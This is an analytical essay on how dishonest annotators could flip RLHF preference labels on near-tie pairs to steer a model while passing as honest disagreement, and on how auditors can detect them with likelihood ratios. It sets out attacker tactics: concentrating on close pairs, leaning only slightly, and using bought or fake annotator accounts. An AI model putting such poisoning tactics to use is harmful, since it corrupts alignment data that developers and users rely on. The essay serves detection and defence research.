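# Malicious label flips on close preference comparisons, and why they look like honest disagreement

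## Preference labels and the dishonest annotator

Preference labels are human judgements about which of two responses from an AI model is better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these judgements to teach qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tact or a readable style. This training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), comes after the model has learned to predict text from a vast body of writing and to imitate good example answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the extra stage is practical because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

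The method depends on the honesty of the annotators, who compare the responses. An annotator who wants the model to lean a certain way can choose the response that leans that way, regardless of which one they think is better. When the two responses are about equally good, this looks like ordinary disagreement. How much that protects a dishonest annotator depends on how developers collect and use the labels.

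### Collecting the labels

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two candidate responses, and an annotator picks the better response. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia built an open dataset of 40,476 such pairs. The team took prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations and generated responses with 17 language models, using two different models for each pair. Three to five annotators then judged each pair independently. They used a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with two slight preferences in the middle, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could reject both responses as invalid, but they could not declare a tie.

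Two outside vendors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. For each pair, the Nvidia team then kept the three labels that were closest to each other, dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them.

Other projects design the screen differently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, participants saw two responses side by side and chose from five options, including "about the same". Lambert's textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Whatever the scale, developers commonly reduce the answer to a single bit before training, recording only which response won.

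Leading companies still use human comparisons. Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) that it engages workers through outside data-work platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks.

### From labels to a trained model

People disagree, so the usual training methods treat each label as the outcome of a chance event. Call the two responses A and B. The preference probability, p, is the chance that an honest annotator drawn at random picks A. The standard way to model it goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who in 1952 tied the probability to a difference between two scores:

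p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d = r(A) − r(B).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, numbers that represent how well each answers the prompt. Equal rewards give p = 0.5. A difference of 0.2 gives about 0.55, a difference of 1 about 0.73, and a difference of 4 about 0.98. Adding ten to both rewards leaves p unchanged, because p depends only on the difference.

Nobody can observe these rewards, so the developer estimates them with a reward model. This is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single score. The rest of the network turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called features (4,096 of them in the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA model), and the new layer computes the score as a weighted sum of these features. The feature difference is one response's features minus the other's. Liu and colleagues point out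 that if the features stay fixed, training a reward model amounts to logistic regression on feature differences, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The annotator's label determines which response counts as the winner, and therefore the sign of the difference.

Training then adjusts the reward model's weights to make the collected labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is −log q, where q is the probability that the reward model gave to the response the annotator picked. The penalty is 0.11 when q is 0.9 and 2.3 when q is 0.1. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a second penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

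Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. Suppose a developer did train a language model to maximise reward, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal solution, the probability of a response equals its probability under the starting model times eʳᐟᵝ, up to a factor that depends only on the prompt. Solve that for r, and the reward becomes β times the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability, plus a constant. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the constant cancels:

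d = β × ( log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B)) ).

Here π is the model being trained and π₀ is the starting model. DPO puts d into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model itself to make the responses annotators picked more probable relative to the ones they rejected.

Both routes assume that the labels follow the probabilities in the model, and neither formula has a term for an annotator who deliberately mislabels. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a paper on assessing annotators and giving them incentives, points out that developers often make this assumption without noticing.

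### Near-ties and clear pairs

Someone asks a chatbot for a birthday message to a colleague, and it generates two acceptable responses. One is short and warm, and the other is a little longer and includes a mild joke. If 52 out of 100 honest annotators would pick the short one, its preference probability p is 0.52. A pair with p close to one half is called a near-tie.

Liu and colleagues also give an example of a clear pair, taken from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on chatbots. The user asks who the president of South Africa is. One response is "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change. The pair is clear because nearly all honest annotators who know or look up the answer would choose the second response.

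Both terms describe the pool of honest annotators, and the few labels on a pair give only a rough idea of that pool. Three honest annotators who are each equally likely to pick either response will all agree one time in four, so a near-tie can look like a clear preference in the data. Wang and colleagues also found the opposite case, pairs whose average rating rounded to zero because some annotators slightly preferred one response and some the other. They published those pairs but left them out of reward-model training.

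### The attacker

A malicious flip is a label that an annotator reports against their honest judgement in order to steer the trained model. The target direction is the response trait that these flips favour, such as praise for one company's products or a softer line on some political question. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, describe the aim more generally as promoting or demoting a chosen set of outcomes.

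A malicious flip is defined by intent, so it can leave the same entry in a dataset as a misclick or a sincere but unusual preference. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) draw a related distinction between random noise, which comes from annotation errors and limited expertise, and flips that an attacker chooses for their combined effect on the model.

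The attacker can change only the labels, because the developer fixes the prompts and responses before any annotator sees them. Researchers have also studied stronger adversaries who insert their own pairs, but *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) describes the annotator who controls only the label as arguably the most realistic case. Such a person might sign up on a crowd-work site or take a job with an outsourcing firm. Wu and colleagues add attackers who never label anything themselves but pay existing annotators, run fake accounts, or hijack real users' devices. Each of these methods takes money or effort, so the usual threat model caps the number of labels an attacker can flip.

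In one respect the attacker in these papers is stronger than most real annotators would be. Yang and colleagues let the attacker choose any labels in the dataset, up to the cap. A real annotator sees only the pairs that come up in the queue, which is closer to one of Wu and colleagues' settings, where the attacker knows and can alter only part of the data. The Nvidia dataset has three to five labels on each of 40,476 pairs, divided among 6,400 people, for an average of about 19 to 32 labels each. Some annotators surely did far more than the average, but an attacker who wanted to label a sizeable share of such a dataset would need accomplices or many accounts.

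False accounts on AI-training platforms seem to be available. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters from the non-profit posed as European residents in online groups that trade in access to these platforms. One contact offered to open an account in a reporter's name on Outlier, which belongs to Scale AI, through an internet connection that would appear to come from a Spanish home. He said he obtained ten false accounts a day. Some of the trade is itself fraudulent, and the reporters paid another seller 100 dollars and received nothing. A third contact complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, and the company told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and investigates suspicious accounts. Much of this evidence comes from people with something to sell. They were also after wages, since accounts registered in rich countries pay more. The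 investigation describes no attempt to steer a model, but it does make impersonation look feasible.

The auditor's job is to find bad labels or limit the damage from them. Yang and colleagues assume a defender who has the possibly altered dataset and knows an upper limit on the number of flips, but has no clean labels for comparison. A company that runs its own labelling project can know more, including which account gave each label and what reason the annotator wrote for it.

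### Why a preference has no answer key

In many labelling jobs, an auditor can check the right answer, such as whether a photograph shows a cat or a sum is correct. Developers increasingly use automatic checks to train models on mathematics and programming. They still rely on human preferences for other tasks. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, where creativity, pace and plot all matter to readers but none is easy to verify.

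Instructions limit annotators' discretion but don't remove it. The Nvidia team asked those who judged computer code to consider whether it had enough comments and followed established style, which leaves plenty of room for taste. Some developers deliberately give annotators more discretion. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), a paper on how much latitude annotators have, quotes Anthropic's account of an earlier project in which the company largely "let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what counts as helpful or harmful. An auditor who thinks a label is odd can't show that it breaks a rule like that.

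Wu and colleagues conclude that "even manual screening of such data cannot reliably identify poisoned instances", because a suspicious label may only reflect an unusual preference. They base this on reasoning about the nature of preferences, which they give when describing their threat model. Their experiments test attacks and automated defences, and did not include human screeners. The reasoning applies to preference labels in general, from the birthday message to the South African president, although an auditor would surely find a vote for Jacob Zuma stranger than a vote for the joke about the coffee.

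### The deniability argument

Near-ties are where the reasoning has most force. Spelled out for them, it runs as follows:

1. Honest annotators often disagree on near-ties.
2. A dishonest label on a near-tie is therefore unremarkable.
3. Auditors look for remarkable labels.
4. Unremarkable labels still change the model that learns from them.

So an attacker who keeps to near-ties can steer the model under cover of honest disagreement.

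On the birthday message, where p is 0.52, 48 in 100 honest annotators would vote for the less popular response. On a clear pair, where p is 0.98, only 2 in 100 would. An auditor who questioned every vote for the less popular response on close pairs would accuse many honest annotators, and an attacker who was questioned could claim to like the joke.

The first three premises are about whether dishonest labels can go unnoticed, and the fourth is about whether they affect the model. The argument needs both, since an unnoticed label does no harm if the model learns nothing from it. The argument also moves from one dishonest label in premise 2 to an attacker who must cast many in the conclusion. The following sections test each premise, beginning with how often honest annotators disagree and why.

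## Why honest annotators disagree on close pairs

The deniability argument first assumes that honest annotators often disagree on near-ties. Published agreement figures test this only indirectly, because most of them average over all the pairs in a dataset, both close and clear. Suppose two annotators agree on 65 percent of pairs. That figure could come from a dataset with no near-ties, where honest opinion splits 77 to 23 on every pair, or from one where opinion is unanimous on 30 percent of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, which are near-ties.

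### How often annotators agree

In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a paper on AI systems that propose research ideas, human annotators compared the ideas in pairs and could call a tie. Two annotators gave the same answer on 44 percent of comparisons and chose opposite winners on 10 percent. On the other 46 percent, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. The sample was small, so the rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 58 percent. If ties had been forbidden, as they were in Nvidia's project, the annotators who called those ties would have had to pick a winner, and some would have disagreed with the other annotator's choice.

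Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, found much more agreement. They had 100 annotators judge the same 400 pairs, each with one AI-written answer and one real answer from Zhihu, Quora or Reddit. Kappa scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.76, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. An AI answer and a forum post probably differ in more obvious ways than two AI-generated research ideas do. The annotators also judged which answer looked more human, so the scores may not reflect preferences alone.

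Other high scores owe a lot to the removal of labels that disagree. The Nvidia dataset with 40,476 pairs has a kappa of 0.890, which Wang and colleagues attribute to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outlying labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.489 on the raw labels of an earlier Nvidia dataset. Keeping only the three closest labels for each pair, as in the later dataset, and dropping the tenth of pairs that were still too divided raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the pairs whose average label rounded to zero, 22 percent of the remainder, raised it to 0.878. Together, the two rounds removed about three pairs in ten.

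Sorting pairs by difficulty is a better test of whether annotators disagree more on close ones. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report figures from an older project in which people compared summaries of online posts. Researchers on that project agreed with each other about 80 percent of the time on the easiest comparisons, between a model's summary and a human-written one, and about 65 percent of the time on the hardest, between two summaries from the same model. Agreement fell as the responses became more alike, but it stayed above the 50 percent expected from guessing, so even the hardest group must have included some pairs with a favourite.

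### What the disagreements are about

In *Diverging Preferences* (2025, first released in October 2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied annotator disagreement in two datasets whose prompts come mainly from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs. Four annotators judged each pair, choosing a winner or a tie and marking each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including those Nvidia had left out of the public release because annotators disagreed too much. Three to five annotators rated each HelpSteer2 response separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the higher-rated response as preferred. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

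The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators had opposing significant preferences on 11 percent of all pairs in MultiPref and 15 percent in HelpSteer2.

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, with only moderate agreement (kappa just under 0.6). The columns below add up to more than 100 percent because one pair can have several causes.

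| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
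| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements, broken output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Differences in length were the most common cause of disagreement. In one comparison, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Annotators also disagreed about how technical an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be, and about two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". Disagreements about refusals came mostly from MultiPref, which includes prompts from an Anthropic collection of harmful requests.

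The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than mistakes, and that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt play a part in over 75 percent of them. Their conclusion is reasonable, but they inferred the causes from reading the pairs. Annotators might disagree about two responses of very different lengths for some other reason, and many pairs that everyone agrees on must also differ in length.

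Their experiments with reward models provide separate evidence that the disagreements were not just noise. The researchers trained models to predict a spread of scores for each response instead of a single score, then tested whether the models could identify divided pairs, those with significant preferences on both sides. They measured the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair above a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best models scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These models are far from reliable, but they would not have beaten guessing if the disagreements had been random slips scattered evenly over the data.

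Ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on the same test, slightly worse than guessing. Small predicted differences in reward did not identify the pairs that divide people, though in principle they should. The models predicted only about two thirds of preferences correctly, so their rewards may have been poor. Still, an auditor can't find divisive pairs just by looking for small reward differences.

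The paper leaves out pairs on which nobody had a significant preference, which probably excludes many of the closest ones. Its argument that disagreement is more than simple noise therefore applies to disputes in which someone felt strongly. When two people each slightly prefer a different birthday message, their choices may well be closer to random.

To study what a forced choice leaves out, *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three AI responses as acceptable or not, with three participants per prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts (79 percent), at least two responses won majority approval, which the researchers call hidden consensus. But participants accepted 65 percent of all responses, and accepting at random at that rate would have produced the same pattern on about 80 percent of prompts. The result is therefore weak evidence that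 people agree on particular runners-up. It does show that they often find more than one response acceptable, even on prompts chosen to touch on religion, language and culture.

### The same annotators in two formats

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (CoMeDi workshop, 2025) asked whether disagreement comes from the pairs, the annotators or the question. They took 720 pairs from Anthropic's public preference data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and had 33 students on a postgraduate computer science course relabel them, with two students judging each pair. The instructions asked about "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined. In one task, the students chose the better response or said that neither was better. In the other, done at a different time with the items reshuffled, they rated each response from 1 to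 5.

In the direct comparison, two students gave the same answer 59 percent of the time and chose opposite winners 19 percent. In the remaining cases, only one had a preference. Kappa was 0.40. When Dsouza and Kovatchev derived preferences from the ratings instead, agreement was 54 percent and kappa was 0.38. They found no evidence that comparing responses gives more reliable labels than rating them one by one, although developers often assume it does.

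A newer study of expert judgements of aesthetics, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), suggests the opposite. Individual experts' rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they made comparisons and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave ratings. Those figures describe whole rankings, in which errors on single pairs partly cancel out.

Students also disagreed with themselves across the two formats. Their two choices matched 60 percent of the time, hardly more often than the choices of two different students in the direct comparison. They chose opposite winners on 12 percent of pairs, less often than two different students did. Some of this inconsistency must come from the change of format, but the result suggests that a good part of what looks like disagreement between people is also present within one person.

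Dsouza and Kovatchev found an overlap of only about 25 percent between the items on which students disagreed strongly in the two formats. They conclude that very few items are ambiguous regardless of format. This is hard to establish with two labels per pair. If p is exactly one half, two annotators choose different responses only half the time, and two independent rounds would both show a disagreement only one time in four. A stable set of near-ties could therefore still produce a low overlap. More broadly, though, they seem right that p depends on the question annotators answer as well as on the pair, and that a different question can turn a near-tie into a clear pair.

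### Three kinds of near-tie

A preference probability near one half does not show what any single annotator thinks. The annotators may be indifferent, they may be divided, or the task may be underspecified. These cases can look identical in a small set of votes, but the results differ when someone asks the same people again or sorts them into groups.

**Indifference** means that each annotator could choose either response. Gooding and Mansoor give a likely example from the summary data. Someone planning a road trip across the United States wonders whether to revisit places from childhood or see new ones. One summary includes only that question, and the other adds a request for the best route. Annotators gave each summary 11 votes. If they were indifferent, each would repeat their own choice only about half the time when asked again. Grouping them by age, country or politics wouldn't explain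 the split, since every group would also split about evenly.

**A divided population** consists of people with firm but opposing preferences. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, imagine a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One response offers comfort through faith, and the other offers a secular message that healing takes time. If half the annotators prefer the first and half the second, p is one half even though nobody is in doubt. Nearly everyone would make the same choice if asked again. If the annotators were grouped by religious belief, each group would mostly favor a different response.

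The sorting works only with the right groups. The same researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants chose among four responses, three of which represented the two ends and the middle of a scale of values. Preferences varied widely within every country, so an auditor who sorted annotators by nationality would miss much of the division. People's average choices also clustered around the middle instead of forming two groups, so real populations will often be less neatly divided than the example about grief.

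When the groups are unknown, the pattern of votes can sometimes reveal them. *TASTE* (2026), a paper on designers' preferences among AI-generated graphics, describes a test based on cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C, but C to A. When five people rank four designs at random, cycles appear 21 percent of the time. They are rarer if everyone shares a weak sense of which designs are better, and more common if there are factions with unrelated tastes. The test can't be used on a dataset with only two responses per prompt, because a cycle needs at least three.

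**An underspecified task** leads annotators to answer different questions. Chua and colleagues give the example of the year in which Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, but Malaysia came into being in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. An annotator thinking of Malaya will prefer the response with 1957, while one thinking of the present country may prefer 1963. If shown the pair again, annotators who always read the question the same way will repeat their choice, but those who see both readings might switch. Sorting annotators by group separates the votes only if the groups tend to read the question differently, as they might if people in Sabah thought of 1963 first.

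The better test is to rewrite the prompt. If it asks when the Federation of Malaya became independent, annotators should mostly stop disagreeing, but a rewrite wouldn't resolve their disagreement over the two responses about grief. Unclear instructions can cause disagreement just as an unclear prompt can. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that annotators who understand "helpful" differently may each be perfectly consistent.

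Medical data suggest that annotators disagree more when a prompt lacks information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, who each decided whether a single AI response met a stated criterion rather than comparing two responses. Physicians disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases where the prompt lacked context or had ambiguous wording, against 13.2 percent where a separate panel of physicians had found no uncertainty. The rate was almost the same, 13.4 percent, where the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, perhaps because physicians find it easy to agree that a response should admit that the science is unsettled. But the uncertainty categories explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so clearer prompts would leave most of it in place.

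On many pairs, some annotators surely care which response is chosen and others don't. Asking the same question twice roughly measures this indifference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs a second time after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side on 34 of the 46 pairs (74 percent) where they had first found one response much better, and on 17 of the 29 pairs (59 percent) where they had found it only slightly better. Some of the other answers may have moved to "about the same" rather than switched sides. The sample is small, and 17 out of 29 is consistent with chance. The results fit the idea that slight preferences involve a lot of indifference, but even strong preferences were less stable than we would expect if annotators all had firm preferences and simply disagreed with each other.

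### Careless work

Low agreement might only show that annotators rushed. If better pay and stricter screening could remove most disagreement, a dishonest annotator would find it much harder to pass off flipped labels as honest disagreement.

Some annotators are careless. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour. Errors in the responses also contributed to 14 to 24 percent of the disagreements in *Diverging Preferences*, and some annotators may have missed the errors.

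But carelessness alone doesn't explain why annotators disagree more often on close pairs. The researchers who compared summaries agreed 80 percent of the time on easy pairs and 65 percent on hard ones, and they presumably didn't stop paying attention whenever the summaries were similar. When they discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95 percent. This supports the objection a little, since discussion can reveal overlooked errors, but it can also clear up different readings of the task or lead someone with no strong preference to go along with a colleague. Annotators who work independently, as on Nvidia's project, don't have these discussions.

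The objection is harder to apply to the physicians, because they had relevant expertise. Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in their judgements. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate of 22.5 percent fell by 0.06 percentage points. A few very harsh or generous physicians therefore weren't the main cause. Random inattention is still possible, since a physician who ticked boxes at random could pass an average number of responses, and no physician judged the same case twice. But inattention doesn't easily explain why disagreement doubled when the prompt lacked information.

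The first premise therefore holds, because honest disagreement is common and grows as responses become more alike. More careful work would reduce it but not remove it. However, some of this disagreement comes from consistent preferences. An indifferent annotator can believably vote either way, but someone who wants comfort through faith, or dislikes long answers, should show the same preference on other pairs. A malicious annotator who claims such a preference has to vote accordingly on those pairs too.

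## What "indistinguishable" means for one label and for many

The second premise of the deniability argument is that a dishonest label on a near-tie is unremarkable. A likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It measures how many times more probable a label is if it comes from an attacker than if it comes from an honest annotator:

likelihood ratio = P(label if attacker) / P(label if honest).

At a ratio of 1, the label is equally probable from a malicious annotator and an honest one, so it is not evidence for either. A higher ratio is evidence of malice, and a lower one is evidence of honesty.

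Privacy researchers use the same ratio to measure how deniable an answer is. Suppose a survey asks whether people have ever stolen anything. Each respondent secretly flips a coin, tells the truth on heads, and on tails flips again and answers according to the second flip. Someone who has stolen will say yes three times in four, compared with one time in four for someone who hasn't. The ratio for a yes is 3, too low to prove much about one person. *A Statistical Overview on Data Privacy* (2020) describes a limit on this ratio as capturing "a type of plausible deniability". In preference labelling, honest disagreement has a similar effect to the coin flips.

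### One label

Suppose honest annotators split evenly between the two birthday messages, and an attacker always votes for the message with the target trait. An auditor who doesn't know whether the attacker wants more jokes or fewer would assign each vote a probability of one half, whether it came from the attacker or an honest annotator. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the label is no evidence of who cast it.

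Suppose the auditor suspects a campaign to favor jokes. On a near-tie, an attacker always picks the joke and an honest annotator picks it half the time, so a vote for the joke has a likelihood ratio of 2. If one annotator in 1,000 is an attacker, that vote raises the chance that this annotator is an attacker to about 1 in 500. On a clear pair, where only 5 percent of honest annotators pick the joke, the ratio is 20 and the chance rises to about 1 in 50. The premise is therefore right about a single label on a near-tie, and one odd vote is weak evidence even on a clear pair.

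### Ten labels, or a thousand

When an annotator judges pairs independently, the likelihood ratios from each label multiply. For someone who always votes for the target side, ten votes on exact ties give a ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1 against honest voting. Three votes on pairs where honest annotators choose that side 5 percent of the time give 20³, or 8,000, to 1. An auditor who wants a ratio of at least 1,000 to 1 therefore needs ten labels on ties or three on those clearer pairs.

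An auditor who doesn't know whether the attacker is for or against jokes needs 11 ties instead of ten. The first vote only shows which way the annotator might lean, and each later vote on the same side doubles the ratio.

A more cautious attacker might pick the target side on 60 percent of ties instead of all of them. Each vote for it then has a ratio of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each vote against it has a ratio of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Because ratios multiply, it is easier to add up their logarithms. The average per label is

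0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020.

Evidence is measured here in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A ratio of 1,000 is 6.9 nats, so the auditor needs about 340 labels on average. By then the attacker has moved about 34 votes to the target side. Luck matters a lot at this scale, and about half of such attackers would still be below the threshold after 340 labels. To catch 19 in 20 of them, the auditor would need about 800 labels from each.

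The same calculation works for any pair. Let p be the preference probability of the target side, and let s be the shift, the amount by which the attacker raises that chance. The average evidence per label is

(p + s) × ln((p + s)/p) + (1 − p − s) × ln((1 − p − s)/(1 − p)).

For small x, ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2. With that approximation, the first term becomes s + s²/(2p) and the second becomes −s + s²/(2(1 − p)). The two single s's cancel, which leaves

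evidence per label ≈ s² / (2p(1 − p)).

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so a shift of a given size is hardest to detect on an exact tie. The number of labels needed is proportional to 1/s², so small leans are much harder to detect than large ones. Detecting a lean to 55 percent on ties takes about 1,380 labels, four times as many as detecting a lean to 60 percent.

The table shows how many labels the auditor needs to reach a ratio of 1,000. The figures use the full formula because the approximation is poor near the extremes (at 5 percent, it overstates the evidence by half).

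| Honest chance of picking the target side | Attacker always picks it | Attacker picks it 10 points more often |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 labels | 343 labels |
| 20% | 5 labels | 245 labels |
| 10% | 3 labels | 156 labels |
| 5% | 3 labels | 98 labels |

Malicious flips are hardest to detect on near-ties, but the attacker's advantage is limited. If the cautious attacker moves from 5 percent pairs to exact ties, the auditor needs about three and a half times as many labels.

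### Many suspects

A ratio of 1,000 isn't enough for an auditor who checks everyone. Among 1,000 honest annotators who each label ten ties, about one will pick the joke every time by chance. The auditor may also have to consider many possible target directions, and screening 1,000 annotators for 1,000 directions takes a million tests.

If the auditor has the honest probabilities right, an honest annotator's chance of ever reaching a likelihood ratio of k is at most 1 in k, however many labels they give. An auditor who requires a ratio of a billion can therefore run a million tests with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsely accusing anyone. Raising the required ratio from a thousand to a billion triples the evidence needed, from 6.9 nats to 20.7. Detecting the attacker who leans to 60 percent on ties then takes about 1,030 labels instead of about 340, and detecting one who always votes for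 the target side takes 30 instead of ten.

### Stealth measured one label at a time

Security researchers often measure stealth differently. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) examined 65 papers on attacks that corrupt a model's training. Researchers call such an attack "clean label" if the altered examples still have the labels a human would give them. The review turns this yes-or-no property into a count called human label disagreement, comparing the label on each of the attacker's examples with a human's. As printed, the formula adds 1 when the labels match, so a higher score actually means more agreement.

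Such a count is useful when an example has a right answer, but not very useful on near-ties. Compare an annotator who votes for the joke on ten exact ties with one who votes for it on five and against it on the other five. A randomly chosen human would agree with about five labels in each record, so the two annotators get the same score, even though their labels favor different responses. If the suspected attacker always votes for jokes, the likelihood ratio is 1,024 for the first record and zero for the second.

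The review also notes that clean-label attacks tend to be weaker. To succeed nine times in ten, one attack had to alter only 0.145 percent of a dataset when it used wrong labels, but 1.5 percent when it used correct ones. These experiments didn't involve preference flips. If preference data behave similarly, an attacker who avoids conspicuous flips has to flip more labels overall, which leaves a longer record.

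### How long the records are

The length of an annotator's record varies widely across datasets. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong preferences are, reports that the roughly 42,000 labels in MultiPref came from 227 annotators, an average of about 184 each. In the Community Alignment dataset, collected by Zhang and colleagues, the median annotator made 67 comparisons. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a public site where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, reports that the site had 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users, or fewer than three each. It also reports that Anthropic's older preference dataset had 338,704 conversations from 143 people, or almost 2,400 each.

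Only some of these labels involve any one trait. In about 13 percent of Community Alignment comparisons, the responses differ in how much they emphasise sustainability, so the median annotator would have judged about nine such comparisons. That isn't quite enough to reach a ratio of 1,000 on exact ties, even against someone who always voted the same way. In about 9 percent of comparisons in the Anthropic data, one response goes along with a violent or illegal request and another refuses. The average annotator would have judged more than 200 of these, enough to expose anything more than a slight lean.

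An annotator can therefore plausibly deny malice over a single label or a short record. That defence is unreliable over a long record if the auditor can name the favoured trait and knows well enough how honest annotators would have voted.

### Naming the trait

Some public voting sites test a user's whole record without specifying a trait to look for. Chatbot Arena's test compares each new vote with earlier votes on the same two chatbots and adds up how unusual the votes are. It checks the total at five random points in a user's first 100 votes. In a small trial, the stricter of two settings flagged 13 of 25 users who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts, and one of 25 normal users. The 12 it missed in the first group behaved oddly only some of the time. *SciArena* (2025), a site for comparing answers based on scientific literature, adopted the same method. *3D Arena* (2025), a site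 for comparing AI-generated 3D objects, flags voters only if the probability of departing that far from the consensus by chance is less than 1 in 100,000. It flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts, and fewer than one would be expected by chance.

These tests check for unusual voting rather than voting that favours a particular side. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tried both approaches on Chatbot Arena data. Its first test calculates how probable a user's votes would be if the user were honest. The test caught attackers who promoted one chatbot and voted at random on the others, but not those who voted like everyone else on the others.

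On exact ties, a test like this can't detect attackers. An honest annotator has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing any particular sequence of ten votes, so ten votes for jokes are no more unusual than any other sequence. The second test in the paper uses the likelihood ratio, which requires a description of how an attacker would vote. If that description is "always votes for jokes", the same ten votes are strong evidence of an attack. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, if the descriptions of the honest annotator and the attacker are both correct, no other test catches more attackers at the same rate of false alarms.

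An auditor of preference labels could get a list of possible descriptions from the responses. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to summarise how the two responses in each pair differ. It used 32 features per dataset, with about four active on a typical pair. A language model then described each feature, for example as "uses emojis", and the researchers kept only the descriptions that matched the feature on new pairs. The network doesn't use the labels, so an attacker who controls only labels can't keep a trait off the list.

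The features also captured much of what annotators cared about, since predictions from them achieved 67 percent of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. The list misses the rest of the signal, and it could also miss the trait an attacker targets. The example features Movva and colleagues give occur in at least 3 percent of pairs, so a short list could easily miss a trait as narrow as praise for one company's products.

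The auditor can test a longer list without needing many more labels, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Testing 1,000 annotators for 32 traits, each in both directions, requires about 890 labels against the attacker who leans to 60 percent. Testing for 1,000 directions requires about 1,030. But if the auditor allows any direction at all, then with 4,096 features some weighting will almost always fit every label in a record of up to 4,096 labels, even an honest record, so a perfect fit is no evidence of an attack. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun list feature counts from 768 for a small early model to 12,288 for GPT-3.

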